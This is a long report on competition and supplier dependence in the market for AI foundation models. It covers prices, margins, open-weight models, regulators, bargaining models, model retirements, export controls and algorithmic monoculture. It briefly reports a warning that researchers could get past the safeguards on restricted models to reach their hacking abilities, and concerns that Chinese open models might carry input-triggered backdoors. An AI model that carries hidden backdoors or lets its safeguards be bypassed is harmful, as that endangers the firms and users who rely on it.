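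Few firms drop a supplier altogether. According to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), only 11% of teams had changed supplier. OpenAI therefore probably lost share mostly because new spending went to its rivals and customers added a second supplier.

### Prices and profit margins

Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the price of text from its GPT-4 models by 92%, or about 12% a month. Kharazian found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month in autumn 2026. According to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI had halved the price of GPT-6 and Anthropic had cut the price of Opus 5.5. Total AI spending rose by only 1.65% in October. If the price and spending figures cover the same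 purchases, businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens while spending almost the same amount.

Falling prices don't prove that competition is strong, because better chips and methods would lower a monopolist's costs too. Margins are more informative. Under Bertrand competition, a supplier's revenue would barely cover the cost of running its models. According to the research company Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its computing and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. That expense includes more than serving customers, so revenue exceeded the cost of serving them by even more. Korinek and Vipra's description of prices in 2024 therefore no longer fits at least one of the two leading suppliers.

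Anthropic attributed the decline between the two quarters mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power, so computing costs contributed at least as much as rivals' prices. The market for computing is more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Fast-growing companies often spend ahead of their revenue, but the loss shows that a healthy margin on each request does not yet cover all of a leading supplier's spending.

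Large customers limit what suppliers can charge. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and these businesses have the most to gain from moving routine work to cheaper models.

### The frontier and the open models behind it

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic topped the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and xAI has become SpaceXAI. On 17 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The order has changed since 2024, but no new company has joined the leaders.

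Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and had a model in the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The case also fits the argument about complementary assets, because few other entrants could have both of xAI's advantages. It benefited from its close ties to Musk's social network X, and Kharazian says SpaceXAI has an immense advantage in computing power.

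There is little sign yet that one company is pulling ahead of the rest by using its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to do this, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Among released models, the lead has passed between companies rather than widened. But a growing lead would appear first in the models a company keeps for its own researchers, so public rankings would show it late.

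Open-weight models restrain all of these suppliers. The best ones come from China and are some months behind the best closed models. On Thomson Reuters' tests, for example, the open GLM-5.2 scored only about two points below Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

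Whether a model at a tenth of the price is a real alternative depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and $0.10 with Ergo, and each failure costs the firm f dollars of an employee's time. Ergo is cheaper overall if

0.10 + 0.35 × f < 1 + 0.15 × f

which holds when f is below $4.50. An engineer on $360,000 a year costs about $3 a minute, so Ergo stops being cheaper once a failure wastes more than a minute and a half. For sorting emails, where a mistake may cost a few cents, it is much the better buy.

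Suppliers of the most capable models can still charge high prices. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models took 69.5% of spending in October. In Menlo's 2025 data, closed models handled 87% of workloads and open models the rest. Open models put more pressure on prices for routine work, such as customer service, whose share of AI spending at Ramp's businesses rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

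Open weights save a firm the cost of pretraining a model but not the cost of running it. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, the model fills a terabyte of memory, so a firm would need several high-end processors to run it, either its own or a cloud company's.

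Several companies now play the role that Azoulay and colleagues envisioned for Meta. Amazon sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a free model if customers run it on Amazon's machines. Chinese developers have supplied the base for much of the recent retraining by Western firms, including Thomson and Cursor with its Composer 2. The prediction that newcomers would be confined to applications was partly right, since these firms did not pretrain a general model. But they changed the weights of one and no longer depend on a leading supplier for the tasks it handles. Applications are also profitable. Menlo Ventures found in its end-of-year report for 2025 that more than half of companies' AI spending went to applications.

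### Tabular models: a market with low entry costs

A much smaller market can support several suppliers of models that predict from tables. Suppose a supplier makes 100 training runs a year on the scale of the largest Kumo Tabular, at about $35,000 each, and employs ten engineers at $360,000 each. Its fixed cost is about $7.1 million a year. If half of revenue is left after running costs, a market worth $100 million a year can support seven such suppliers. In the first year of the earlier example, it took a market of $100 billion to support five.

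Data are not much of an obstacle either, because developers can pretrain on artificial tables and build on existing open models. The best general models, from companies including NVIDIA, Google and Prior Labs, already score close to one another on public tests. A retailer can easily compare them by giving each the same table of past customers, and can change supplier without rewriting instructions or retraining anything.

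Low costs do not guarantee many independent suppliers, however. NVIDIA earns most of its money from processors and Google from advertising, so either could offer a tabular model for little or nothing to support its main business. Prior Labs, which sells access to its models, would find that hard to match. If this market becomes concentrated, the most likely cause is that many firms will use whichever model comes with their database or cloud service, particularly when the differences in accuracy are small.

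### What competition authorities have done

Authorities began to study foundation models early, partly because they had been slow to act on search and social networks. Much of their recent work concerns how suppliers reach customers and the deals suppliers make with larger technology companies.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority had already opened a case about Meta's own assistant in the app. Access to WhatsApp's users is the kind of complementary asset that Azoulay and colleagues describe, though the case concerns consumer assistants more than models for firms.

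The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under merger rules. In *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, the economics consultancy Fideres notes that the CMA did its early work on foundation models before it came under new leadership, which Fideres calls "business-friendly".

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report in January 2025 on three partnerships between cloud companies and model developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. In July 2024, the FTC, the US Department of Justice, the CMA and the European Commission had issued a joint statement that raised similar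 concerns about control of inputs and partnerships between firms.

The CMA set out the most detailed list of risks in April 2024. Companies that control computing power or data could restrict access to them, companies with many existing customers could distort choice among models, and partnerships could extend the power of already dominant companies. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* also considers whether winner-takes-all dynamics might develop. The CMA was less concerned in its first review, in September 2023, when it counted at least 160 foundation models released since 2018 and regarded competition as healthy. The policy journal InterMedia criticised that conclusion as indecisive. The number of models is also a poor guide to concentration. By mid-2025 there were many more, yet three suppliers had 77% of business use in Menlo's survey.

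Merger rules can miss some of the ways large companies absorb smaller ones. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the model developer Inflection and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" and suggest giving authorities stronger powers to act before a deal takes effect, because companies can move valuable knowledge long before a court undoes a merger. They also propose common standards for programming interfaces, so that firms can change supplier more easily, and requiring dominant suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms.

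Asoni and colleagues are less worried about integration. They counted 88 acquisitions between 2015 and 2025 by Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and 102 by all the other companies in chips, cloud computing and models. Most of the acquisitions were of application companies. They argue that such links can fund research and create new competitors, as when NVIDIA backs small cloud companies that compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That is plausible for cloud computing, but NVIDIA's support also makes those companies more dependent on the dominant chipmaker.

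## What are the risks of depending on a model supplier?

A firm can be stuck with one model supplier even when the market has several good ones. Once it has built its contract review or customer service around a model, the supplier can raise the price, withdraw the model or start selling a competing product, and the firm needs time to respond. Economists have modelled how this dependence affects prices and effort on both sides, and several real cases occurred in 2026.

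### How a supplier and a firm divide the revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a bargain between the producer of a general model and a specialist that adapts it for one market. They first agree on the share δ of revenue that goes to the producer. The producer then builds a model with performance a₀, and the specialist raises its performance to a₁. Revenue equals the final performance. In the version they solve in most detail, costs rise with the square of each side's contribution:

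producer's cost = c₀ × a₀²

specialist's cost = c₁ × (a₁ − a₀)²

Each side keeps improving the model until the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The producer contributes δ / 2c₀ and the specialist (1 − δ) / 2c₁, so raising one side's share leads the other to invest less.

Suppose a legal-software company adapts a supplier's model for contract review. It employs lawyers, so an improvement in this field costs it half as much as it costs the supplier. With c₀ at 0.02, c₁ at 0.01 and amounts in millions of dollars, the formulas give:

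| Terms | Supplier's share | Supplier adds | Firm adds | Revenue | Supplier's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the firm | 0% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Highest joint profit | 33% | 8.3 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Equal profits | 42% | 10.6 | 28.9 | 39.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Best for the supplier | 67% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Above the supplier's best share | 80% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 |

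Even a supplier that could dictate the terms would take only a two-thirds share, because at 80% the firm would adapt the model so little that the supplier's own profit would fall. This holds only while the firm can improve the product more cheaply than the supplier can. If the supplier's costs are the same or lower, its most profitable share is 100%. A firm's position therefore weakens as general models get better at its speciality without its help.

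The firm's other protection is the ability to walk away. In the basic version, both sides earn nothing without a deal. If the software company could earn $12 million with another supplier, it would refuse any supplier share above 52%. Compared with the terms that are best for the supplier, the software company's profit would rise by at least $3.7 million, while the supplier would lose only about $0.8 million.

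Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many specialists, each one contributes, free-rides or abstains. A contributor pays to adapt the supplier's model. If the supplier takes 60% of revenue, a firm spends a dollar on adaptation only if that dollar brings in more than $2.50. A free-rider sells the model unchanged because its share of revenue covers its costs but further work would not be profitable. An abstainer stays out of the market. Free-riders are probably the easiest for a supplier to replace, since they have added nothing to the model.

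### Fees for fine-tuning and for use

Suppliers usually charge by volume instead of taking a share of revenue. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, one supplier serves two competing firms and sets a fee for each unit of fine-tuning data and another for each use of the finished model. The firms see each other's quality before they set their prices. Demand for firm i, whose rival is firm j, is

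demand = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

where p is price and q is quality, which rises with the amount of fine-tuning data. θₚ and θ_q measure how readily customers move to a cheaper or a better rival.

If customers never moved between the two firms (both θs zero in the paper's formulas), the supplier would charge for fine-tuning exactly what the computing cost and earn all its profit on use of its model. It would offer fine-tuning to sell more use, so it would have little reason to keep offering it if it found a better way to do that.

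Competition between the firms changes both of the supplier's fees. When customers care more about quality, the firms fine-tune more and the supplier charges more for it. This always raises the supplier's profit and lowers the firms' profits. Stronger price competition lowers the fine-tuning fee, and the firms' profits can rise if they save more on fees than they lose by charging lower prices. Cheaper computing always benefits the supplier, but it can hurt the firms when fine-tuning is already expensive. This is because they use more data, which they must pay to prepare, and the supplier can charge more for each use of the better product.

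The firms in this model have only one supplier, so the results apply to firms that cannot switch. Real suppliers have less power over fees when a customer has a good alternative.

### How experience with one model ties a firm to it

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* adds a rival supplier, which arrives in the second of two periods. In the first, the original supplier sets a fee and decides how open to make its model. Openness covers everything that makes adaptation cheaper, from good documentation to downloadable weights. It also helps the rival, because the firm can reuse public tools and methods with another model. Experience has the opposite effect, since much of what staff learn about one family of models does not carry over to others. If Q is the quality the firm wants to reach, its costs in the second period are

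cost of staying = cQ² / [(1 + k × past use) × (1 + supplier's openness now)]

cost of switching = cQ² / [(1 + supplier's past openness) × (1 + rival's openness)]

where k measures how much experience reduces later costs. If both suppliers then offer the same terms, the firm stays when k × past use is at least as large as the first supplier's past openness.

The supplier's best strategy depends on k. The table uses one set of the paper's parameter values, in which the firm earns 5 per unit of use and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5.

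| k | First fee | First openness (maximum 1.5) | Firm's later choice | Supplier's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Switches | 7.8 | 35.5 |
| 0.21 | 2.5 | 0.36 | Stays | 8.1 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 | 40.5 |

When experience matters little, the supplier charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the firm leave. When it matters a lot, the supplier lowers the fee to encourage long-term use. The firm does worst when experience matters moderately, where the supplier keeps the fee high and withholds tools that would make leaving easier.

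A rule that forced full openness would raise the firm's profit to 35.5 in the middle case. In the last case it would lower the firm's profit from 40.5 to 35.5, because the supplier could no longer keep the firm as a customer and would charge the high fee at once. The paper calls this an openness trap when the rule also lowers the total benefit to suppliers, the firm and its users. With these values, that happens only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to 0.267, where the analysis stops. The trap can disappear if staff can use their experience with the rival's model.

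The paper also considers joint ownership, as when the data company Databricks bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023. A merged company pays no internal fee and adapts its model more, but in the main version it cannot use the rival's model. With the same values, a merger raises joint profit only if k is above about 0.12, because below that, access to the rival's model is worth more.

The firm in this model considers only the current period, which is a serious simplification. A careful buyer can lower the cost of switching in advance by keeping a second supplier's model in use or by storing its tests and instructions in a form that works with any supplier.

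### Retired models and the end of fine-tuning

A firm that rents a model, unlike one that owns a bespoke model, depends on its supplier to keep it running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three for specialised versions, but previews may get only two weeks, and it can act faster for safety or legal reasons. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, announced its retirement on 11 June 2026 and will shut it down on 11 December, 16 months after release. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months after announcing their retirement. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

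Customers who fine-tuned a model are worse off. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new and inactive customers earlier in the year, and it will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining ones on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its version on 14 January, eight days after it loses the ability to train another. It can write instructions for a newer model, or use its training examples with another supplier or an open model, but it cannot take the fine-tuned weights with it. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the decision "kind of hurts the main appeal" of the company's services.

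Suppliers can also withdraw the tools around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Agent Builder and for the dashboard where customers tested models. Firms that kept their tests there had to move them just when they needed those tests to compare replacements.

Price rises have been a smaller problem so far, because suppliers have mostly cut prices. But when a supplier retires a model, a firm's bill can rise even if the price list doesn't change, because the replacement may cost more per request or produce longer answers.

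### When a government cuts off access

Customers can also lose a model without the notice that comes with a scheduled retirement. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models overnight, three days after the public launch of one of them, Fable 5 (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The US Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable or the related Mythos model. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

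A US company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and access the models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5. It relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, 19 days after it became unavailable.

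The department took the new position that remote access to a model was an export that needed a licence. Mayer Brown notes that under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export. One customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If the government's reading stands, a firm with foreign staff could lose access to other AI services in the same way.

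Few firms could have come to depend on Fable in three days, so the damage was probably limited. An order against a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would be far more serious. It might also affect more than one supplier. In the same month, OpenAI scaled back the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026).

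### When a supplier enters its customers' market

A supplier knows which uses of its model sell well and can offer competing products itself. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for using Claude in legal work. Investors feared that such tools would take revenue from established software companies, and software and services shares lost $830 billion in value over six trading days, according to The Financial Express' *Thomson Reuters shares rally after CoCounsel AI tool draws 1 million users* (2026).

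Thomson Reuters was one of the companies affected, although it used Anthropic's models in its own legal assistant, CoCounsel. Its shares rose by more than 11% on 24 February, when it announced that CoCounsel had reached a million users and Anthropic named the company as a customer, but they were still down more than 30% for the year. These price changes reflect investors' quickly changing fears, not lost sales or the number of law firms that replaced CoCounsel with Anthropic's tool.

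In the bargaining model, the threat of entry could hurt a firm even if the firm loses no customers. Suppose the supplier in the contract-review example could earn $14 million by selling its own legal tool. It would then refuse any share below 40%, and the software company could earn at most $15 million. Because the company's own alternative is worth $12 million, the two would settle on a supplier share between 40% and 52%. The supplier's threat to enter changes the terms in the same way as the firm's threat to leave.

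Thomson Reuters and its competitor Harvey both responded by reducing their dependence. In August 2026 they launched their own legal models a day apart, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Harvey built its model, Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters built its model on Alibaba's Qwen. Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters compared using outside models to renting a house, which provides a roof but no equity. But he said the company's CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude, and Thomson Reuters had expanded its partnership with Anthropic in May.

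### Using several suppliers

Half of the US businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Having two suppliers gives them an alternative when they negotiate and a fallback when a model fails. The protection is weaker if each supplier handles different work, because a firm that uses one for programming and the other for customer service may have no tested replacement for either.

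A second supplier protects a firm well against one company's price rise, outage or entry into the firm's market. But if both suppliers are American, it gives little protection against a US government order that restricts all the most capable American models. To prepare for such an order, a firm needs an older or less capable model that it has already tested on the same work, or model weights that it holds itself.

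### Open weights and the Chinese supply

A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids several of these risks. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Western firms already use them widely. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try cheap models, so the share among all businesses is likely much lower. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen alone.

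The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models, and as of mid-October 2026 it had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower approach based on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models. The procurement bans matter most to firms that sell to the government. These firms may need a second version of their product built on a different model.

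The US government could still adopt harsher measures against Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The administration also considered using the Entity List and supply-chain restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that the release of Kimi K3 revived the push for a ban. A government would struggle to stop people from running files they have already downloaded, but a large company is easier to police because its auditors, insurers and customers ask what is in its products. Liability alone could lead a cautious firm to stop using a model that is still legal.

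The companies arguing about a ban have money at stake. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter on 24 July defending access to open weights, and several of them sell the chips and computing that run open models. Anthropic, which competes with those models, did not sign. But according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capabilities and potential misuse. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to remove their competition. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that a ban would weaken US competition because start-ups and researchers rely on these models.

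Senator Tom Cotton has warned that Chinese models used by companies such as Airbnb and Cursor could contain backdoors, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A firm can keep its data from reaching China by running the model on its own hardware, but this would not remove a backdoor, and further training might not either. Firms could also face questions about their own products if a court or regulator acted on a claim about how the model they built on was trained. In June, for example, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet to train on Claude's answers.

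The supply of new Chinese models is also uncertain. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to outside data centres abroad in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers under pressure from this rule and from American rivals that are blocking the use of their models for training. China could also limit releases. The law firm Baker McKenzie points to a speech in which President Xi Jinping praised the open sharing of models but said openness needs limits, and the firm advises companies to review what they depend on. Commercial terms can change as well. Alibaba has said it wants to charge its biggest users.

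This would hurt firms that plan to rebuild on each new release, as Fin and Thomson Reuters do, though any copy a firm already has would still work. On the earlier estimate, Thomson's gain from training was worth about seven months of general progress, so a product like Thomson's would soon fall behind if its base model stopped improving.

Firms can choose an open model from elsewhere, such as Amazon's Ergo, Mistral's Large 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. These developers may also stop releasing the weights of new models. Meta released its Llama weights through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights.

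### What switching costs in practice

Most of the cost of switching suppliers comes from rewriting instructions, reconnecting software and checking that answers are still good enough. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move, especially if the supplier also provides the development tools. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare answers, speed and cost. It also offers a tool that helps move a firm's code to a newer OpenAI model, which makes staying with OpenAI cheaper relative to leaving.

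To switch models, firms that trained their own version have to repeat the training. Thomson Reuters can afford this, and Hron says nothing necessarily ties the company to Qwen. A smaller firm would mainly need to have kept its training examples and tests outside the supplier's systems.

Suppose a firm that only rents models has 20 applications, and an engineer needs five days to move each one to the same supplier's next model or eight days to move it to a rival's. If the engineer is paid $360,000 a year, or about $1,440 per working day, moving all 20 would cost about $144,000 with the same supplier and $230,000 with a rival.

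| Move | Engineer days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| To the supplier's next model | 100 | $144,000 |
| To a rival's model | 160 | $230,400 |
| Extra cost of leaving | 60 | $86,400 |

When a supplier retires a model, the firm has to spend $144,000 on moving to a new one, even if it stays with the same supplier. Switching to a rival at that point costs only $86,400 more. Spread over the 16 months that GPT-5 lasted, that is about $65,000 a year, so a firm spending $500,000 a year on the model would gain by switching if the rival were about 13% cheaper and equally good. Between retirements, the rival would have to be about 35% cheaper for the firm to recover the full $230,400 in the same time. Retirement is therefore the cheapest time to switch, provided the firm has tested the rival before the notice period ends.

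A firm can measure the gap between five days and eight, which is the practical counterpart of k. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* suggests comparing teams that have used the current supplier's model for different lengths of time. Each team adapts both that model and a rival's to a new task, with the same quality target. If experienced teams are faster only with the current model, the firm is becoming tied to it. If they are faster with both, most of what they have learned will carry over to the rival's model.

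## Does using the same models make competing firms more alike?

A firm's competitors can usually choose the same model supplier. General models might therefore help small firms catch up with large ones, because a firm no longer has to employ people who can train a model. They might also lead rivals to make the same decisions and mistakes. Researchers call this risk algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

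### Bespoke AI mostly helped larger firms

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues studied US public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, when using AI usually meant hiring people to build it. They measured a company's AI investment by the share of its workers with AI skills. They scored each skill in 180 million job advertisements by how often employers asked for it together with machine learning, computer vision or language processing. They then searched the job histories of 535 million people for the highest-scoring skills, such as deep learning.

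An increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers was associated with 19.5% more sales and 18.1% more employees over the eight years. Sales began to grow two to three years after the hiring. Successful companies might have had more money to hire AI staff, so a second test used the universities each company had recruited from before 2010. Companies with ties to universities strong in AI research could more easily hire AI graduates later, and the hiring explained by these ties also predicted growth. The extra sales came mainly from new products, and sales per worker did not rise.

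After adjusting for other differences between companies, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with about 20% more sales in the largest third of companies, 18% more in the middle third and no measurable change in the smallest third. All the companies were public, so the results don't cover corner shops or start-ups.

Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a rise of about 120 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which has a 10,000-point scale, and of 1.4 percentage points in the largest company's share of sales. These estimates are only weakly significant, and other differences between the industries may explain them.

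Babina and colleagues attribute the large companies' advantage to their data. The fixed cost of building a model would produce the same pattern, since a large company spreads it over more predictions. General models greatly reduce that cost but don't remove differences in data, so how much they help small companies depends partly on which explanation is right.

### Do general models help small firms and entrants?

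Large companies still lead in adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links records of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage centrally, to the financial accounts of US public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt, but among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee.

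The gap could be different for AI in general. The comparison leaves out private companies and companies on OpenAI's other plans, such as ChatGPT Business, which smaller companies may prefer. It also counts a large company that uses only Claude as a non-adopter. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as contractors.

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, 49.9% of the largest 1% of firms had adopted AI by 2025, though adoption had grown faster in relative terms among smaller firms since 2018. Faster relative growth doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. For example, if adoption rose from 2% to 8% among small firms and from 20% to 50% among large ones, it would quadruple among small firms, but the gap would widen from 18 to 42 percentage points.

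Spending is even more uneven. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of firms had invested in AI, but many smaller ones were only beginning. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, which appears to describe the same survey, the median firm expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026 and the mean was $8.3 million. Median revenue was $46 million and mean revenue was $3.5 billion. A firm at both medians would spend about 0.08% of its revenue on AI, compared with about 0.24% for all the firms together, so large firms are investing more even relative to their size.

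The best evidence that general models help newcomers comes from *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which compares small areas within the same city. After ChatGPT appeared, areas with high AI exposure gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas, with nearly eight more small firms and about three fewer large ones. The paper's explanation is that generative AI lowers the fixed cost of starting a business and does some of the work of scarce managers, so founders can start with fewer people. The increase does not show that the new firms survive or take customers from established companies.

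Access to a general model doesn't reliably help existing small firms. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners an assistant built on GPT-4. They could not rule out that the assistant had no average effect on revenue and profit. Later models give better advice, but owners still have to ask useful questions and judge which answers to follow.

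In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. In the Richmond Fed figures, the average gain in labour productivity was 1.8% in 2025. If four-fifths of those firms had gained nothing, the rest would have had to gain about 9% on average. The surveys differ, but together they suggest that a minority of firms has made most of the gains.

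Those firms may not be the ones with the best access to models. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find that firms that use AI in more parts of the business perform better, although successful firms may also find it easier to spread AI widely. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI to firm-specific knowledge, which AI-skilled employees help to build. If that still holds when the models are rented, large firms with such employees will keep part of their earlier advantage. None of this research measures whether general models have changed market shares.

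### Three lenders and one applicant

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. The table includes a middle case, in which the lenders follow a shared verdict half the time and decide independently the other half.

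| For 10,000 good applicants | Independent errors | Half shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, all lenders | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Applicants whom at least one lender refuses | 2,710 | 1,855 | 1,000 |
| Applicants whom all three refuse | 10 | 505 | 1,000 |

Every column has the same number of mistakes, but a shared model concentrates them on the same people. This also hurts the lenders, because each applicant all three refuse is a good customer that none of them gets.

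A shared model also has an advantage for lenders. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly accepts one bad applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, 27% of bad applicants can get a loan by applying to all three, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model and so make the same errors.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that arguments like this one assume that every firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. They argue that if the number of places is fixed instead, monoculture changes who is left out but not how many, because an applicant whom the model wrongly ranks low loses a place to someone else. For example, if three candidates apply for two jobs and the rankings are random, each has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

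This objection fits hiring better than lending. An employer with two vacancies hires two people, but a lender that finds more good borrowers can usually raise more money. They acknowledge that a fixed supply of credit is only a first approximation. Real lenders probably fall between the two cases, so a shared model would exclude more good borrowers than independent models would, but the difference would be smaller than in the table.

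### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm can lower the quality of firms' hires. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluators or an outside algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the firms' evaluators make independent mistakes.

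One version of the model sets the probability of each possible ranking as

probability = φ^(−d) / Z

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is the evaluator's accuracy and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. With φ at 2, a firm's own evaluators put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. With φ at about 2.17, the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Averaging over who hires first, the model gives these expected values for a firm's new employee:

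| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both used their own evaluators.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. Suppose the first firm uses the algorithm and mistakenly hires the middle candidate. If the second firm uses the same list, it picks the best remaining candidate 68% of the time. Its own evaluators are less accurate overall, but they would pick that candidate 76% of the time because they judge the candidates independently.

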